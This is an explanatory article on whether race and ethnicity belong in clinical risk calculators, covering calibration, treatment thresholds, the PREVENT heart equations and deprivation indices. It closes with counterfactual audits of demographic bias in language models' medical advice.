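A risk model produces a probability, such as a 6% chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Doctors and apps turn this into advice by recommending treatment to people whose risk is above a threshold. Guideline writers usually try to set the threshold where the benefits of treatment just balance its drawbacks, including side effects and lost time. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) calls this the point of indifference, because a patient exactly at the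 threshold has no reason to prefer either choice.

Count the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise become ill as 1, and let $c$ be the cost of treating anyone. For a person with risk $r$, the expected gain from treatment is

$$r(1-c) - (1-r)c = r - c.$$

Treatment is worthwhile when $r$ is greater than $c$, so the threshold is $c$. For years, American guidelines recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, to people with a ten-year risk of at least 7.5%. That threshold implies that the cost of treating 1,000 people equals the benefit to 75 people who needed treatment. The expected gain, $r - c$, is 0.005 for a person with a risk of 8% and 0.125 for a person with a risk of 20%. An error in someone's estimated risk therefore changes the advice only if it moves the estimate across the threshold, and it does the most damage when their true risk is far from the threshold.

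### Calibration and equal error rates

A threshold works only if the predicted risks are accurate. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 5 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 5% become ill. A model can be calibrated for the whole population but overestimate risk in one group and underestimate it in another. People in the two groups with the same predicted risk then have different actual risks, so a single threshold corresponds to a different actual risk in each group.

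Some people instead judge fairness by error rates. They want ill people in every group to be equally likely to be missed, and healthy people in every group to be equally likely to be treated needlessly. A well-calibrated model usually doesn't meet this standard when one group has more illness. In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 people, the model gives everyone a score of 5% or 20%, and doctors treat people who score above 10%.

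| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 5% | 800, of whom 40 become ill | 400, of whom 20 become ill |
| People with a score of 20% | 200, of whom 40 become ill | 600, of whom 120 become ill |
| Total who become ill | 80 | 140 |
| Ill people missed | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 140 (14%) |
| Healthy people treated | 160 of 920 (17%) | 480 of 860 (56%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the model misses half the ill people in group A and a seventh of those in group B. It also leads to needless treatment for many more healthy people in group B than in group A.

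Better data would not remove the conflict unless it made the predictions perfect. Let $p$ be the share of a group that becomes ill, $a$ the average score of those people and $b$ the average score of everyone else. In a calibrated group, the average of all the scores is $p$, so

$$pa + (1-p)b = p, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \frac{b}{1-a} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If two groups have the same $a$ and the same $b$, they must also have the same $p$. Groups with different rates of illness can match on both averages only if the model gives a score of 100% to everyone who becomes ill and 0% to everyone else. (With more than two possible scores, the error rates at one threshold may match by luck, but the averages still cannot.)

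Calibration seems a better standard for treatment advice than equal error rates. To miss fewer ill people in group A, doctors would have to treat some of its members who score 5% while leaving people with the same score in group B untreated. Doctors would find it hard to explain to a patient why her group's error rate should decide whether she gets a drug.

### Three diseases with and without race

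Coots and colleagues compared advice with and without race for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They started from three models that doctors already used to guide treatment or screening, all of which included race. The risk thresholds were 7.5% over ten years for statins, 1.67% over five years for drugs to prevent breast cancer, and 2% over five years for lung CT scans. The researchers used a national health survey from 2011 to 2018 for the first two diseases and a screening trial with about 54,000 participants for lung cancer. About 90% of them were White, so the researchers reweighted the trial data to match the American population.

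They lacked the data to train new models without race, so they averaged it out of the old ones. For a person with other characteristics $X$, the race-unaware risk is

$$P(\text{disease} \mid X) = \sum_r P(\text{disease} \mid X, r) \, P(r \mid X),$$

where $r$ runs over the racial and ethnic groups. Suppose a smoker's risk of lung cancer would be 2.6% if he were Black, 1.9% if he were White and 1.0% if he were Hispanic or Asian. If 15% of people with his other characteristics are Black, 75% are White and 10% are Hispanic or Asian, his race-unaware risk is about 1.9%. This is what the original model would give him if he were White. But if he is Black, his estimate falls from 2.6% to 1.9%, and he no longer qualifies for a scan.

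White people's estimates changed little in the real data too, because they dominate the average. Without race, the estimates were too low for Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer. They were too high for Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer and for Hispanic people's risk of lung cancer. The effect on advice was much smaller:

| Disease | People who get the same advice with and without race | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Extra net benefit from race, per 10,000 people |
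|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

A net benefit of 1 is equivalent to treating or screening one person who needs it, with no downside. Including race in the heart model was equivalent to treating about two more such people in every 10,000, an improvement of about 0.5%. Black people gained most for heart disease, Asian people for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer, but no group gained more than 17 per 10,000. Most people's risk was too far from the threshold for race to change their advice. Those whose advice did change were mostly close to the point where the benefits and downsides of treatment or screening are equal.

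Two of the study's assumptions make race look more useful. Coots and colleagues treated the race-aware models as correct, although they may contain errors. A developer would normally use other variables to make up for leaving out race, but the researchers did not. But they also assumed that treatment has the same value for everyone who needs it, so they may have underestimated the value of race if some groups benefit more from early treatment. They tested for such differences by age and found similar results.

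A more accurate risk estimate may also fail to address the main problem. Black women in the United States are less likely than White women to get breast cancer, but their death rate from it is 40% higher. Better predictions of who will get the disease would not do much to reduce that difference in deaths.

### A diabetes test at 1.3% or 1.8%

Race makes a larger difference to estimates of diabetes risk. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used survey data on about 18,000 adults. When a model used only age and body mass index, about 2% of Asian adults with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes, while just under 1.5% of White adults with a predicted risk of 2% had it. Adding race and ethnicity largely corrected these errors. Adding waist size, family history, income, insurance and several other factors instead of race and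 ethnicity did not, which is a problem for people who hope to replace race with the factors it stands in for.

Take Anita Rao, an invented Asian American woman. A model without race puts her risk at 1.3%, and a model with race puts it at 1.8%. Screening is worthwhile above about 1.5%, so including race changes her advice from no test to a test. Suppose the test costs $100, including her time. A threshold of 1.5% then implies that finding a case is worth $100 ÷ 0.015, or about $6,667. If 1.8% is her true risk, her expected gain from the test is

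$$0.018 \times \$6{,}667 - \$100 \approx \$20.$$

A person with a risk of 10% would gain about $567, but both models would recommend the test to that person anyway.

The $20 is an average. Of 1,000 women like Anita, 18 have diabetes, and finding it early could matter a great deal to them. The other 982 would take a test they did not need. An app could also recommend the test to Anita without knowing her ethnicity by lowering the threshold to 1.2% for everyone. People whose true risk is 1.2% would then lose about $20 each, on average, from unnecessary testing.

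Again setting the cost of a test at $100, Coots and colleagues estimated that including race was worth about $1.50 per person across the population. The gain was nearly $8 for Asian adults, about $1.60 for White adults, who avoided some needless tests, and about 5 cents or less for Hispanic and Black adults. The advice changed for 16% of Asian adults, 7% of White adults, 4% of Hispanic adults and 3% of Black adults. An app with many Asian American users therefore has more reason than most to ask about ethnicity. Elena Yoder is 52, and both models would probably put her risk well above 1.5%, so knowing her ethnicity would not change this recommendation.

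### When leaving race out makes predictions worse

Some researchers conclude that leaving race out of risk predictions can harm minority patients. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in southern California after surgery for bowel cancer. Predicting whose cancer is likely to return helps doctors decide how closely to monitor each patient. Within three years, the cancer returned in 9.5% of White, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander, 13.0% of Hispanic and 13.8% of Black patients.

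A model that predicted cancer recurrence without using race was well calibrated overall but not for Black patients. It overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 1.51 for Black patients and fell to 1.09 when the model included race. The table shows the errors when doctors use a threshold of 5%. A false alarm is a patient whose predicted risk was above the threshold but whose cancer did not return.

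| Group | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| All patients | 7.2% | 7.3% | 68.2% | 69.9% |

Including race made calibration more equal across groups but widened the gap in false-alarm rates between the best and worst groups from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. This is the same conflict as in the invented example. The model missed about as many recurrences overall, but more of them were in White patients and fewer in everyone else.

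The benefit to patients is less clear. Including race raised net benefit from 65.2% to 66.2% of the maximum possible for Hispanic patients and from 65.7% to 67.5% for Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but lowered it from 72.5% to 70.9% for Black patients and from 62.7% to 60.4% for White patients. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely would have achieved 67.5%, better than either model. These differences are small and could be due to chance, so the study is weak evidence that including race improves care, though it is good evidence that doing so can improve calibration.

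Results for other cancers are also mixed. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* found that a model was best calibrated for every group when it included race. With race included, the model identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced breast cancer, but fewer of the Asian and White women. In *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, a study of bowel cancer and the growths that can lead to it, the procedure for choosing predictors did not select race. When the researchers added it anyway, the odds were only 8% higher for African Americans, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

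Race can also help a model interpret data that are less complete for one group, as with doctor's visits. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines family history of bowel cancer, which raises a person's estimated risk of the disease. If Black patients' records are more likely to leave out a relative's cancer, a blank entry is weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient than for a White one. The paper compares a model without race with one that allows family history to count differently for Black patients.

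The same reasoning fails if the error is in the outcome the model predicts. Coots and colleagues warn that including race could then increase the bias. In the cost-predicting program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, including race could have lowered Black patients' scores further.

### When there isn't enough care for everyone

Race matters more when a treatment is too scarce for everyone who would benefit to get it. The threshold then depends on supply and may be far above the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Suppose statins are worthwhile above a risk of 7.5%, but there are only enough for people above 12%. A Black patient with a true risk of 13%, whose risk a race-unaware model estimates at 11%, would miss out on a gain of 0.055. Without the shortage, a patient with a true risk of 8% and an estimated risk of 7% would miss out on only 0.005.

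In the heart data, a threshold of 12% limited treatment to the quarter of people at highest risk. Using race would then add about 80 per 10,000 to the net benefit for Black patients, which was about 533 per 10,000 without race. If only half of Americans could be tested for diabetes, the threshold would rise to about 6%, and using race would benefit minority groups about ten times as much as it would without the shortage. Using race still improved the breast cancer model very little.

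People who object to race in risk scores could leave it out of a statin calculator with little harm to most patients, because statins are not scarce. Leaving it out would do more harm in a program that chose which 300 of 5,000 people got a nurse's call. But including race there would benefit high-risk Black patients at the expense of lower-risk patients in other groups, so the shortage also makes the decision more contentious.

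### Replacing race with neighbourhood

The heart model in the three-disease study is now out of date. In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations, which leave out race and add kidney function. Doctors can also enter a measure of blood sugar, a urine test and the patient's ZIP code, which the software converts into a Social Deprivation Index score. According to *Social Determinants of Health and Clinical Outcomes in Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, the score runs from 0 to 100 and combines local rates of poverty, limited education, single-parent households, rented homes, overcrowding, households without a car and adults without work.

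PREVENT typically gives much lower risks than the old equations. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that using PREVENT with the old thresholds would have led to 107,000 more heart attacks over ten years. The American guideline of March 2026 therefore adopted PREVENT with lower thresholds. According to *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton, 2026), the guideline recommends statins at a ten-year risk of 5% or more and lists them as reasonable from 3% after a discussion with the patient. It also lists them as reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 at lower risk who have high cholesterol or a 30-year risk of at least 10%.

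*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect using survey data on 24,199 adults and the version of PREVENT without the deprivation score. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of each group that takes statins or qualifies for them.

| Group | Firm recommendation only | Including cases where statins are "reasonable" |
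|---|---|---|
| Black | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| White | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | −0.9 | +11.0 |
| All adults | −1.6 | +11.6 |

Black adults lost the most under the firm recommendation and gained the least under the broader one. Diao and colleagues think this is probably because the old equations gave Black adults a higher starting risk. They worry that the change could widen existing gaps, since Black adults are less likely than White adults to take statins when guidelines recommend them and more likely to die of heart disease.

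*Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of adults eligible for statins rose from 39.8% to 54.3% under the 2026 guidelines, while only 2.1% lost eligibility. Black adults made up 10% of the population studied and 16% of those who lost eligibility, but this difference may be due to chance because only 80 people in the sample lost eligibility.

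Adding the deprivation score did not close the racial gap. Wright and colleagues applied PREVENT to 50,123 primary care patients in Nashville, nearly all of whom had a deprivation score. Among patients not taking statins, switching from the old equations with a 7.5% threshold to PREVENT with a 3% threshold raised the number of eligible White patients by 32.7% and lowered the number of eligible Black patients by 4.7%. The deprivation score narrowed the gap in estimated risk only by lowering other patients' estimates, so it would not have helped more Black patients qualify for treatment.

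### Is the new calculator more accurate?

Losing a statin recommendation is harmful only if the patient needed the drug, and the old equations often overestimated risk. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old equations and PREVENT on 6,098 people (39% White, 27% Black, 22% Hispanic and 12% Chinese American). Depending on the risk category, the number of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths over ten years was 50–64% of what the old equations predicted and 81–115% of what PREVENT predicted. The two calculators were about equally good at ranking people by risk.

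Of the 506 people who lost a statin recommendation, 25 (4.9%) had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease. That is almost exactly the 5% at which the new guideline recommends treatment, so most of them probably lost little. But the figure combines all racial groups, so Black patients who lost a recommendation may have had a higher risk. Wright and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same cohort that found PREVENT underestimated risk for White, Black and Hispanic people.

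PREVENT has also done well elsewhere. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found it more accurate than the old equations in nationally representative data on deaths. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* (Downie, Joo and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,998 adults in Baltimore, 56% of them Black and many poor. When a person who later died of heart disease or stroke was compared with one who did not, PREVENT gave the first person the higher risk 77% of the time, and the old equations did so 71% of the time. However, only 55 people died of these causes, and the study did not test calibration, which treatment thresholds depend on.

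PREVENT may also underestimate people's risk without a statin, which they need to know when deciding whether to take one, because many people in the data behind such models take statins later. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) followed 193,885 patients in southern California. Among those with a predicted risk of 7.5–10% who did not take statins, PREVENT predicted an average risk of 8.6%, but 13.5% had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease. This gap probably exaggerates the error, because people who had a heart attack before starting a statin counted as untreated.

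The optional data can make PREVENT better for one group and worse for another. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 542,848 adults. The table shows predicted cases of cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, divided by actual cases. A figure of 1 is ideal, and one below 1 means the equation underestimated risk.

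| Group | Basic version | With blood sugar, urine test and deprivation score |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Chinese | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Southeast Asian, excluding Vietnamese | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| All Asian adults | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| White | 0.84 | 0.63 |

The extra data corrected the overestimate for Asian adults as a whole, but made the underestimate for White adults much worse. More than 70% of Asian adults and more than 75% of White adults were missing at least one of the two laboratory results, so it is hard to tell how much the deprivation score contributed. In the table, the basic version overestimated risk by 39% for Korean adults but by only 4% for Southeast Asian adults, so adding a single "Asian" category to the equations would probably not solve the problem.

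### What an address says about a person

A deprivation score describes an area, and a resident may be very different from the average. Suppose a ZIP code covers a wealthy district of 20,000 people, 5% of whom are poor, and a neighbouring district of 10,000 people, 40% of whom are poor. The ZIP code's poverty rate is about 17%, which doesn't describe either district. A lawyer and a cleaner living there get the same score. Researchers use the term "ecological fallacy" for the assumption that what is true of an area is true of each person in it.

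ZIP codes are a particularly rough measure because the US postal service designed them for delivering mail. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* (Reddy, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) cites a Michigan analysis in which ZIP codes placed 49% of people in the wrong municipality. According to the paper, smaller areas such as census tracts may give a more accurate picture. Smaller areas would separate the two districts in the example, but they could not distinguish a lawyer from a cleaner on the same street.

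The choice of measures also affects which areas look deprived. For example, two areas might each have 30% of residents in poverty. One is in an expensive city, where most people rent and few own a car. The other is in the countryside, where most people own a cheap house and need a car to get to work. The Social Deprivation Index counts renting and having no car as signs of deprivation, so it gives the city area a worse score. An index that relied heavily on house prices would give the rural area a worse score. Critics of the Area Deprivation Index, another widely used American score, argue that it gives house prices too much weight and makes poor districts of expensive cities look well off. A developer who switches from one index to the other could therefore change who gets help, even with no new information about the residents.

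Asking people about their own circumstances avoids these problems, but it may not improve predictions much. Downie and colleagues tested poverty, education, home ownership and employment as additions to PREVENT. Only unemployment was strongly linked to deaths from heart disease and stroke after they accounted for PREVENT's estimate. Unemployed people died of these causes at more than three times the rate of employed people with the same estimated risk. Yet adding unemployment improved the predictions only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance. About half of the unemployed people gave disability or poor health as the reason, so unemployment may partly have been a sign of illness.

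Some developers have kept race in their models. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* describes a model that includes race because an area score might describe individual patients inaccurately. Over three years, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event. The researchers estimated that removing race would lower a typical Black patient's predicted risk by about 3 percentage points. This is much smaller than the 15-point gap between the groups, which suggests that the model's other variables already captured most of the difference.

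### Using both in Britain

British doctors use a heart-risk calculator called QRISK. Wright and colleagues report that the first version, in 2007, included an area deprivation score, and the second, in 2008, added self-reported ethnicity. The current version, QRISK3, includes both, so two people can get different estimates because they differ in ethnicity or because one lives in a poorer area.

There is some evidence that race and deprivation provide different information. Wright and colleagues cite an American study in which accounting for socioeconomic status narrowed but did not eliminate the gap in death rates between Black and White people. They suggest that race may be an imperfect proxy for harmful conditions that a deprivation score misses. This supports testing the British approach in the United States, but it does not show that American patients would get better advice from it.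 Developers would still have to compare how many people's treatment changed and what happened to them.

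## Do language models change health advice with the user's identity?

A risk calculator uses race only if its developers put race into the formula. But a name or a remark about someone's background can affect a chatbot's answer even if no developer meant it to. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to answer whatever people type. In most audits so far, stating a patient's race has changed these models' medical recommendations only slightly. Homelessness, income and sexual orientation have sometimes mattered more, and the results depend heavily on how researchers convey the patient's identity.

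### How a counterfactual audit works

Researchers test for this bias with a counterfactual audit, in which they change only a person's apparent identity and check whether the advice changes. They keep the medical facts fixed, whereas under the formal definition of counterfactual fairness, anything that race affects would change too.

Suppose an auditor wants to check the chatbot in Elena Yoder's app. The auditor writes a set of cases, such as a 52-year-old woman who has had stomach pain for two weeks and asks whether to see a doctor. The next choice is the demographic cue, the signal that tells the model who the patient is. It could be a label such as "Hispanic woman", a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. The auditor then makes one version of each case per identity, leaves every other word unchanged, and sends each version to the model several times. The last step is to compare the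 answers with those for a reference patient, often a White man or someone whose identity the prompt does not mention. For group $g$, the average difference over $n$ cases is

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\bar{y}_i(g) - \bar{y}_i(\text{ref})\right],$$

where $\bar{y}_i(g)$ is the average answer to case $i$ when the patient belongs to group $g$, such as the share of runs in which the model recommends seeing a doctor.

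Repeated runs are necessary because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The noise floor is how often two runs of the same prompt disagree. Suppose the chatbot sends the White version of the patient to a doctor in 90% of runs. Two runs of that prompt will disagree $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of the time. If an auditor ran each version once and found that 18% of the answers changed when the patient became Hispanic, that would be no evidence of bias. If the Hispanic version lowered the rate to 80%, the answers would differ $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 26\%$ of the time. The average difference of 10 percentage points is easier to interpret than either figure because random changes in opposite directions cancel out.

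Noise floors can be high. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of a clinical program that gave different answers to the same prompt 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The paper also cites an audit in which adding a demographic label changed 20.3% of answers to medical exam questions. Without the noise floor for the models in that audit, it is impossible to tell how many of those changes the label caused.

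### Audits that found differences

In 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about race and medicine, and every model repeated some debunked claims. Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to produce racial stereotypes when asked to invent patients.

The best-known audit of medical decisions, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), began with 500 invented emergency cases. The researchers wrote 24 versions of each case, one with no stated identity and 23 with labels such as Black, low-income, homeless or bisexual. They asked nine models how urgent the case was, which tests to do, and whether the patient should be admitted or needed a mental health assessment. The final version of the study covered 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers, according to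 Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients. They recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that these patterns remained after correction for multiple testing and that clinical guidelines did not explain them.

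In the 2024 version, labelling a patient as Black, Native American, homeless or transgender raised the average urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to about 15 to 18 more urgent ratings per 1,000 patients. The effects on mental health recommendations were much larger. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend an assessment for a homeless patient than for one with no stated identity.

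Some of the same researchers later ran a similar audit on dizziness, whose causes range from inner ear problems to stroke. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 100 cases, each in 34 versions, and asked five yes-or-no questions about each version. They repeated everything ten times, for a total of 2.04 million answers. The models referred Black transgender women for mental health care 12.2 percentage points less often than patients whose identity the prompt did not mention. The gap was 9.1 points for Black homeless patients and 7.7 points for homeless patients of unstated race, so describing a homeless patient as Black widened it by only 1.4 points.

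These results are the opposite of those in the emergency cases, where models recommended more mental health assessments for homeless patients. Low income also had opposite effects, leading to fewer tests in the emergency cases but raising recommendations for brain scans by 4.0 points in the dizziness cases. The two audits used different models and different questions, and either difference could explain the reversal. Still, the results are hard to describe as one fixed prejudice that affects every decision.

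### Differences in wording and care plans

A model can recommend the same treatment to everyone but explain it less clearly to some people. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) had one small model, Llama 3 8B, answer 500 medical questions for each of 84 patient profiles, which combined four age groups, three sexes and seven ethnic groups. Answers for Native American and Pacific Islander profiles were the hardest to read. Answers for intersex patients required about 24.6 years of schooling by a standard readability formula, compared with about 22.6 for men and women.

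This is weak evidence of unequal advice. The more serious problem was that all the answers were hard to read, because text that requires more than 22 years of schooling is too difficult for almost everyone. Kondrup and Imouza also generated separate questions for each profile, so some differences could come from the questions. They reported only results with a p-value below 0.05, so readers cannot tell how many comparisons found no significant difference.

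In another audit, *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (2025), GPT-4 wrote 100 nursing care plans for each of 96 profiles, all for the same case of a heart patient who insulted a nurse after the nurse failed to insert a drip. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings, and plans for less educated patients were 10% more likely to mention family support. The repeated runs make the results precise for this case, but do not show whether the differences would appear in other cases.

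### Which child is at higher risk?

In some audits, researchers ask a model to compare two people directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked seven chatbots which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese, "all other conditions" being equal. The children differed only in sex, race or ethnicity, family income, or whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The questions covered six topics, including diet, sleep and family history. The table shows the number of topics, out of six, on which each chatbot chose the child from the group named in the column when both children had the same risk factor.

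| Model | Black rather than White | Hispanic rather than White | Low-income rather than high-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Grok-4.1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen-3.5 Plus | 4 | 6 | 6 |

These differences are far larger than those in the emergency cases, but the wording of the question makes them more likely. Obesity is more common among Black, Hispanic and low-income children in the United States, so a chatbot may be repeating a statistic. That is still a poor answer when the chatbot has been told that everything else is equal, because much of the difference in obesity rates comes from conditions such as access to healthy food. But the test does not show that the parents of a Black child and a White child would receive different advice.

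The chatbots disagreed about whether the rural or the urban child was riskier. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to where the models came from, saying that Western models chose the rural child and Chinese models the urban one. Their table contradicts this, because Qwen, a Chinese model, chose the rural child on all six topics.

### Pain treatment

Pain is a good subject for an audit because doctors have no objective measure of it and, in the United States, treat it less often in minority patients. Researchers had also found differences by race and sex in the answers of the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Young and Matthews tested whether newer models had the same problem. They used six emergency cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a public collection written by a clinician. Each prompt used a label or a name to identify the patient as a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man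 or woman. They compared each patient with a White man identified in the same way.

In a trial run where the case included the patient's own pain score, the models copied that score in 61% to 100% of their answers. An audit using such cases would find equal ratings and could miss bias, because the models were not assessing the pain. Young and Matthews therefore replaced the score with a description of how the patient behaved.

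The main audit covered 17 models in 24 combinations of model and settings, and made 1,386 comparisons between a patient and the White man. Of these, 25 had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about 69 if there were no real differences and the tests were independent. The tests shared the same reference answers, so they were not independent, and 69 is only a rough guide. None of the differences remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings.

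A study can also find no significant differences because it is too small. To check for this, Young and Matthews used equivalence tests, which show whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. On a pain scale from 0 to 10, the data ruled out a difference of more than one point in every comparison. For the Q-Pain cases, the data ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. This is strong evidence that these models rated pain almost equally across groups on these cases.

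The evidence on opioids is less precise. The six emergency cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. The Q-Pain cases gave much more precise estimates, but 9 of 238 comparisons still could not rule out a difference of more than 10 points in how often the model offered an opioid, and 68 could not rule out a difference of more than 5 points. More than half of the configurations tested on Q-Pain offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly offer one more often to anyone else.

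When Young and Matthews corrected only for the seven comparisons for each model and outcome, six differences remained statistically significant, all of them higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients. The largest was for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with its reasoning mode on, which offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men. Offering opioids more often is not necessarily better care, since opioids can be addictive.

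The choice of model made a much larger difference. For the same White man, Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 in 93%. Gemma's rate rose by about 25 points when the researchers ran it at higher numerical precision through an online service instead of on their own computer. A hospital's choice of software could therefore affect pain treatment far more than the patient's race does, at least in this task.

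The audit has several limits. For each emergency case, Llama 3.2 gave the same pain rating regardless of the patient, so its ratings are weak evidence about bias. Young and Matthews wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results. They also restricted the models to short, structured answers, which would hide any differences that might appear in a longer conversation. None of the three proprietary models they tested was its developer's strongest.

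### How a model learns who is asking

Few people begin a health question by stating their race. A chatbot is more likely to have a stored name, earlier messages and the user's writing style. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether an audit's results depend on which of these cues it uses. They sent three models 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law. A typical health question described unexplained weight loss and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether to see a doctor.

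The researchers used four cues to convey race: a stored note with the user's name, a stored note stating the user's race, an earlier conversation with a person of that race, and a translation of the question into African American English. For each question, they measured how far each cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They then checked whether different cues shifted the answers to the same questions in the same direction.

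When the type of cue was the same, such as a name, the changes in advice for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98. When the race was the same but the type of cue differed, the correlation was only about 0.66. For example, if a typically Black name makes a model more likely to recommend a doctor for a headache and less likely to recommend one for a rash, a correlation of 0.98 means that a typically White name has nearly the same pattern of effects. Much of the apparent effect of a user being Black may therefore come from having any name in the prompt.

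The audits of emergency and dizziness cases compared labelled patients with patients whose identity the prompt left out, so some of the differences they found may come from adding any label, even "White". That cannot explain all the differences, because high and low incomes had opposite effects on testing in the emergency cases. But comparing patients from different groups who have the same type of cue is better than comparing a patient who has a cue with one who has none.

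Tonneau and colleagues then asked how often the choice of cue would change an audit's conclusion. They treated each combination of model and topic as a separate audit, nine in all. In eight of the nine, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race got the better outcome, with error margins that did not overlap. Since there was only one exception, at least two of the three models must have had such a reversal on health questions. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference 32% of the time.

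The majority result may be wrong, however. Results based on dialect and earlier conversations differed from it most often, and these cues are closer to what a chatbot receives in ordinary use than a note stating the user's race. Some of the reversals may also be too small to matter, since an audit with hundreds of thousands of prompts can detect tiny differences. Names and earlier conversations usually produced nearly equal outcomes for Black and White users.

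The cues give different results partly because models often fail to recognise them. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often each model identified the user as Black when the cue was meant to indicate a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
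| Name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

If a name-based audit finds no bias, the model may have treated everyone equally, or it may not have associated the names with a race. When Llama predicted that a user was Black, it was about 5 percentage points more likely to recommend seeing a doctor than when it predicted that the user was White. GPT-5.2 showed no such difference on health questions.

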